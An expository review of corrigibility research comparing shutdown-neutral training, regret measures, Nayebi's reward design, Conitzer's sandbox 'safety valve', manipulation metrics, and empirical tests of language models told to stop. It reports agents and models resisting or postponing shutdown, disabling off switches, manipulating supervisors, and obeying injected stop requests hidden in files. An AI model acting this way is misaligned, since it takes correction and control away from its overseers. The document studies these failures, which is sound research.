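In the main test environment, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end by four more steps. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The table shows scores for four policies, without discounting.

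| Policy | Average coin value | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay shutdown | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Never delay shutdown | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay half the time | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay half the time, but miss the coin in short runs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three policies have the same usefulness even though their average returns differ. Usefulness measures how well an agent works in the time it has and excludes what it loses by having less time. An agent that never delays shutdown gives up a third of the value it could have had, but its usefulness is no lower because the score compares its short runs only with other short runs.

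Thornley and colleagues chose this definition deliberately. If usefulness were the average number of coins, the most useful agent would always press the delay button, and the score would reward a preference for longer runs, which they want to remove. They also don't want an agent that never presses the button, because an agent that preferred shorter runs might hasten its own shutdown.

After 131,072 training runs each, ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ten trained with an ordinary reward for coins averaged 0.20 and 0.94. When there are two lengths to choose between, a neutrality of 0.99 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, and 0.20 to about 97 to 3. DReST also worked when the coins differed in value and the reward no longer corrected for this by dividing by m. With one coin worth 1, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the other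 was worth between 0.1 and 10, though 0.5 is still a fairly lopsided split of about 89 to 11.

Thornley and colleagues describe the "shutdownability tax" in this setting as small, meaning that DReST agents need little extra training, since they learned to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary agents. Thorstad instead measures the tax in coins lost and reaches the opposite conclusion. If the coin that requires a delay were worth 100 instead of 3, an ordinary agent would collect 100 per run and a neutral one would average 51, yet both would have a usefulness of 1. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, but with two equally likely run lengths the loss can't exceed half of the best return.

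Both claims are correct, but they concern different losses. Thorstad says that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who extended DReST to deep reinforcement learning in 2026, acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness.

### From a coin toss to an off switch

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random whether to delay its shutdown in the grid can still be safe in the world, because its choices have different effects there. In the grid, the agent decides exactly how long a run lasts, whereas in the world every choice leaves some chance of every length, so the agent can only shift probability from one length to another. They compare an agent that gives something up for such a shift to a person who is happy to let a coin decide between two options but then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to eliminate this self-defeating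 behaviour.

Suppose somebody orders a robot to shut down. If it complies, there is a 99% chance of a short run and a 1% chance of a long one. If it resists, the chances are reversed. A short run yields 5 coins and a long run 10, but resisting costs one coin in either case.

| | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 5 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 8.95 |

A robot that maximises its average payoff resists, with a compliance regret of 3.90. A neutral robot compares the payoffs at each run length (5 with 4, and 10 with 9), finds that resisting is worse in both cases, and complies. Thorstad likens this reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you end up in jail, you'd be better off having kept the money. That argument is mistaken because it ignores how paying affects your chance of going to jail. The neutral robot similarly ignores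 how resisting affects the length of its run, which is why it complies.

The argument holds only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of complying that is better for at least one length and no worse for any other. If blocking the off switch yielded an extra coin in both columns, the neutral robot would block it. Thornley and colleagues call their argument for neutrality in uncertain environments plausible but "somewhat speculative", and they haven't tested it. Their agents had no neural networks, and each one trained in a single grid with no element of chance. The researchers plan to train agents in a variety of grids and then test them in grids with an element of chance.

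Hudson briefly objects that this approach can reduce performance, as Thorstad's example shows, and that it falls short of corrigibility because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. In the table, the neutral robot gives the long run the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 99%. After a shutdown order, it might therefore spend its last minutes hiding spare parts in case the shutdown fails. An ordinary maximiser would give a 1% chance of survival a weight of only 1%.

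The 2025 paper doesn't reply to Hudson, but it does explain why small probabilities matter to the design. An agent that considered a certain length impossible could never change its mind, whatever it observed, and would bet any amount against that length. The small probabilities also keep the robot from choosing at random. If complying guaranteed a short run and resisting guaranteed a long one, the robot would have no preference between them and would resist some of the time. These reasons support the assumption that the small probabilities exist, but they don't address what the robot might do with the 1% chance.

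### Which losses does each design remove?

Both designs stop the agent from acting on the interruption loss, but neither reduces it. When a shutdown goes through, the transformed robot and the neutral robot stop earning, like any other robot. The transformed agent's compliance regret is zero under its new reward function. The neutral agent has no single reward function for calculating compliance regret, but for any given length it gains nothing by giving up earnings to resist.

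Both designs also remove the loss from evasion, the 0.160 that a robot gives up by taking the detour when it could have gone straight to the goal. The transformed agent doesn't need the detour because it loses nothing by refusing. The neutral agent doesn't take it because the detour is slower in the runs where the robot gets past the tile, and the agent gives no weight to making such runs more likely.

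Transformed and neutral robots behave differently when the tile is a hazard, such as a faulty floor panel, rather than a supervisor's off switch. As explained earlier, the principal would then prefer the detour. A transformed robot takes it, because the designers haven't designated the panel as an update channel and the robot can't refuse a breakdown. A neutral robot takes the direct route, provided it considers an early shutdown possible either way, and the principal loses 0.135. Neutrality therefore causes losses even when nobody wants to correct the agent. Its advantage is that designers don't have to list the channels in advance, and the agent has no reason to fight a shutdown through a channel they forgot.

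The two designs also differ on goal updates, because the transformation covers any update sent through a designated channel, while POST covers only how long the agent runs. If a delivery to dock A takes as long as an updated delivery to dock B, an agent that satisfies POST may prefer dock A and accept a loss to prevent the update. Designers could avoid this by treating an update as the end of one agent's trajectory and the start of another's, but they would then have to train the agent to be neutral about the timing of updates as well as shutdowns.

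## Does low regret show that an agent is corrigible?

Low regret does not always mean that an agent is corrigible. Hudson's transformed robot has zero compliance regret under its new reward function and accepts shutdown, but an agent can also have zero regret and still disable its off switch. Corrigibility doesn't guarantee low regret either, since a perfectly corrigible agent can leave its principal badly off.

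### Corrigible but harmful, helpful but incorrigible

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent in a one-round version of the off-switch game, using one example of corrigibility without net benefit and one of net benefit without corrigibility.

In one example, the assistant's action is worth −2 to the human, a shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves whatever the assistant proposes. An assistant that always waits for approval and never lies meets all the 2015 conditions that apply to a single round. The human still ends up with −2, so the human's regret relative to an immediate shutdown is 1. The example is harsher than necessary, because no policy could have benefited this human. If a shutdown were worth 0, the corrigible assistant would still leave the human with −2, and the whole loss would come from the human's failure to reject the action.

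In the other example, the action is worth a small positive amount, say 0.5, and a shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables the off switch and acts without telling the human. The human gains 0.5, the most any policy can achieve, so the principal's regret is zero.

Compliance regret is also zero here if the human decides sensibly, because an assistant that waited would get approval and earn the same 0.5. The assistant disables the switch even though it gains nothing by doing so. Zero compliance regret doesn't determine whether an agent resists or complies when both are equally good, so Hudson adds a bonus to break such ties.

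### Safety rewards that outweigh the task

Nayebi's own design replaces the single reward with five, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing the expected scores on a set of side goals, such as keeping the power on.
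5. **Task:** the ordinary usefulness of the action, limited to between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five terms. The weights must be far enough apart that it can never raise the sum by acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable side effects for the sake of the task. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting alone then raises the deference term by 20. It lowers the truthfulness, impact and task terms by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so waiting is better by at least 1.

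With a reward function like this, low regret is good evidence of corrigible behaviour. If every unapproved action loses at least 1, an agent whose regret is 0.01 can take such actions at most 1% of the time. The margins for lying and for avoidable impact are 5 and 0.5. Adding the three limits gives a failure probability of at most

(1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) × regret = 3.2 × regret

or 3.2% in this case. The robot in the tile example has no such margin, because its reward function pays it 0.135 for evading the tile.

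The guarantee weakens if the assistant has learned its rewards imperfectly. An error of up to 0.01 in the learned total adds 0.04 to the regret in the formula, which raises the limit to 16%. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires the error to be small for every possible history, which a low average error on test data doesn't establish.

Longer games are harder still, because each margin must exceed the most that later rounds could add or subtract. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, later rounds can together count nine times as much as the present one. Nayebi finds that, even in the best case, adjusting the weights is enough only if γ is below 1/3, and suggests clipping the rewards otherwise. The upper bound on failure also grows with the number of rounds, and with γ close to 1/3, ten rounds multiply it by nearly 30,000.

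The one-round design benefits the human on average if Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions hold, but it can still lose value compared with a less deferential assistant. In the earlier case where 99% of crate moves were good and the human chose wrongly 10% of the time, this assistant would wait every time and lose the human 0.34 per decision.

In a 2026 workshop version, Nayebi measures impact relative to what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing at that step, rather than to an unchanged world. This version also penalises changes to the assistant's set of values. Since the comparison is with inaction, the penalty should also apply if the assistant blocks a change that people were already making.

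None of this protects an assistant whose values an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if another program eventually stops running, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. But checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

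### A robot that wants to be shut down

Compliance regret can also be zero because shutdown increases the agent's reward. The robot in the tile example would benefit from shutdown after its delivery if it lost 0.1 reward for every step it ran and stayed on unless the tile shut it down.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Detour, deliver, stay on | −0.470 |
| Step on and off the tile until it shuts the robot down | −0.287 |
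| Direct route, deliver, stay on | −0.240 |
| Direct route, deliver, then return to the tile until it shuts the robot down | −0.077 |

Under the best policy, the tile shuts the robot down on step 2 half the time, after the robot has incurred penalties of 0.171. Otherwise, the robot receives a reward of 0.590 for delivering its parcel, steps back onto the tile on step 8 and tries again every two steps until the tile shuts it down. Its penalties then average 0.574, which leaves a net reward of 0.016. Averaged over the two cases, the net reward is about −0.077.

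The detour is now the worst of the four, so the robot no longer gains by blocking the tile. If the compliant set excludes only policies that block correction, the best policy is compliant and compliance regret is zero. But under that policy, the robot provokes its own shutdown, which the 2015 paper's third condition rules out. If the compliant set also excludes policies that provoke correction, the best remaining policy is to deliver and stay on, and compliance regret is −0.077 − (−0.240) = 0.163.

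If designers use potential-based shaping to make the charge harmless, as they could with the bonus for staying on, the robot gains nothing by returning to the tile and so has no incentive to seek shutdown. But the detour is then worth 0.135 more than the direct route again, which restores the incentive to resist shutdown.

### Shutdown as a safety valve

A desire to be shut down might be useful in a very capable system. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a useful task as its secondary goal. An AI too weak to reach its off switch would do the task, while one strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off. Conitzer credits Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and especially Goldstein and Robinson, with closely related proposals.

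The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it, and a simple shutdown button lies just outside it. For example, a single visit to a certain public website might open the inner sandbox. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to talk people into clicking links, could shut itself down at once.

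The AI might also find worse ways to reach its goal. It could shut itself down destructively, build other AI systems to make sure that it stays off, or delay the shutdown while it rearranges the world to make its plan more reliable. Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to open the inner sandbox.
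- Developers build and test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI breaks out and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one depends on people's restraint, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also rely on an AI that has never managed to reach the button, and then suffer badly when it does.

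Even if the valve works, it doesn't make the AI corrigible in the broader sense. An AI with the goal of being shut down has a reason to resist any update that would remove that goal, just as the dock A robot has a reason to resist an update to dock B.

### Manipulating the person in charge

An agent can leave its off switch alone and still avoid correction by influencing the person who would use the switch. Compliance regret detects this only if the compliant set excludes manipulation, which requires a definition of manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using regret itself to define it.

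In their model, an agent can either leave a human alone or replace the human's way of acting with another. Let h_a be the policy that the human follows after the agent takes action a, and let R* be the human's own reward function. Then

Override regret(a) = max V(h_b, R*) − V(h_a, R*), where b ranges over the agent's possible actions

An action overrides a human's preferences if it leads them to behave in ways that have high regret under those preferences. For example, a manipulative advertisement makes people buy things that do them little good, while an informative one can help them get what they want.

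Suppose perfect decisions about a robot are worth 1 and a supervisor's own decisions are worth 0.8. If the robot talks the supervisor into approving everything, the supervisor's decisions are worth 0.3.

| Robot's action | Override regret if it has only the first two options | Override regret with all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the supervisor alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Talk the supervisor into approving everything | 0.5 | 0.7 |
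| Make the supervisor decide perfectly, by any means | – | 0 |

When all three options are available, leaving the supervisor alone counts as a mild override, but brain surgery that made the supervisor perfectly rational would not count as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the measure has "no natural zero or default" and that their model doesn't yet include ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

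An agent that tries to minimise this regret therefore gains by taking over an imperfect human's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument against blind obedience.

An agent that is slightly unsure what a human wants can have a reason to change the human's preferences, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the human's present preferences lead to a value of 5. The agent could instead make the human want something very easy to get, which is worth 9.5 by the new preferences and 4.97 by the old. If the agent gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being the correct ones, changing the preferences is worth 0.01 × 9.5 + 0.99 × 4.97 = 5.015, slightly more than the 5 from leaving them as they are.

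The human's behaviour after the change can't show which preferences are correct, because it could be the same whether their preferences have genuinely changed or the agent has overridden them. The formula can be used to identify an override only after somebody has decided that the original preferences still count.

### How much can people change the agent?

Alexander Turner has proposed a measure that doesn't use a reward function for the agent or the principal. It asks how much influence a person's present behaviour has on the policy that the AI will follow later:

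Corrigibility(π_AI; s, n) = max I(π_H now; π_AI at time n), given the present state s and the AI's present policy

Here π_H is the person's policy, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies that the person can think of and carry out.

Suppose a supervisor installs one of four new policies in a robot. If the robot always ends up with the chosen policy, the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The measure drops to 1 bit if the robot cancels half of the corrections at random, and to 0 if the robot disables the update mechanism first. The measure also falls if the supervisor has fewer policies to choose from, even if the robot cooperates fully.

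In Turner's example, a human and an AI each try to decide whether a room will be red or blue, and the human can type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. An AI that immediately disables the terminal, or always forces one colour, gets the minimum score. An AI that manipulates the human scores lower the more often it succeeds. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the human could choose to ignore it. Turner distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the result still depends on what the person wants. For example, people who have been honestly persuaded still buy red shoes if they like red and blue shoes if they like blue, while people who have been manipulated buy red whichever they like.

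The measure avoids the scaling problems of regret, but it ignores how much a correction is worth. Four slightly different ways to park the robot contribute as many bits as four different jobs. An AI can have a perfect score if it always does the opposite of what people type in, or if it kills the supervisor just before carrying out the supervisor's last correction. The principal's regret would be large in both cases if R* reflects what people care about. Turner says the measure is hard to apply in practice and unsafe for a capable AI to optimise.

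Max Harms, who argues for building AI systems whose only goal is to be corrigible, accepts that some function could measure corrigibility in principle, but thinks that explicit metrics tend to keep people from noticing better, related concepts. An agent that is exactly indifferent to its stop button would have zero compliance regret with respect to the button, but it might still release a weapon that kills everyone, because people can interfere with its plans in other ways.

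Harms's scoring rule for a simple shutdown problem has the same difficulty with manipulation. The agent earns 50 points if the principal can give commands, 100 for following them, and −200 for manipulating the principal. Honest obedience therefore scores 150, while manipulation scores at most −50. The rule works only if the agent already has the right concept of manipulation, and even physical interference is hard to define. If a person is planting flags around a field, a robot may be in the way wherever it stands, so it has to guess where the person wants to go. Harms later proposed a more formal measure, but concedes that it almost certainly misses part of what he means by corrigibility.

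### What language models do when told to stop

The regret measures describe the best policies for a reward function, but a trained system may not follow any of those policies, because it does not necessarily maximise reward. It might accept shutdown even when resisting would earn more reward, or resist even when it gains nothing by doing so. Researchers therefore also test behaviour directly.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent working on a programming task and measures what a language model does next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its authorised operator. The paper tests seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

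The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The table compares Terminal-Bench results with the signature check to those from earlier runs without it. The last column is from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result that the model read, so stopping was the wrong response.

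| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

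Gemini looks compliant in the first two columns, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests. Corrigibility means accepting correction from the principal, not from just any text that claims authority. Fable 5 often ignored requests it couldn't verify and almost always complied with those it could, which is closer to what a principal would want.

Doubts about authority don't explain every refusal. In the developer recordings, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a request but still postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

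Some of the results are consistent with an agent that weighs the value of finishing its task. Models complied most often when they were told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes, so they had little to gain by continuing. Such an agent should also resist more as it nears the goal, since the reward is closer. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. But on Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, partly because Qwen became less suspicious of the requests.

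The test covers only how a model responds to a request that has already arrived, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would appear fully compliant. It also covers only goals given in the model's instructions, not goals the model may have acquired in training.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a chance to prevent their own shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

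Thorstad accepts that this is some evidence of shutdown resistance, but notes that the resistance caused no significant harm in the experiment and that most of the results for the other models suggest it isn't widespread. The rates aren't directly comparable with those of Biyani and colleagues, who tested newer models on different tasks and gave them no shutdown script to tamper with.

### Why a rate of resistance isn't a regret

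If we score the maths task by the number of problems solved, compliance regret is the number of problems that a shutdown would leave unsolved. This number is the same for all thirteen models, so their resistance rates differ because they respond differently to the same incentive.

A refusal rate also leaves out how much the principal loses from each refusal. Suppose one model refuses 1% of shutdown requests, with a loss of 100 per refusal, and another refuses 10%, with a loss of 1 per refusal. The principal's average loss per request is 1 with the first model and 0.1 with the second, even though the second refuses ten times as often.

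Nayebi's formula turns an agent's regret into a limit on how often the agent misbehaves. But the formula requires a known reward function that penalises every violation by a known margin, and nobody has such a function for the models in these tests.
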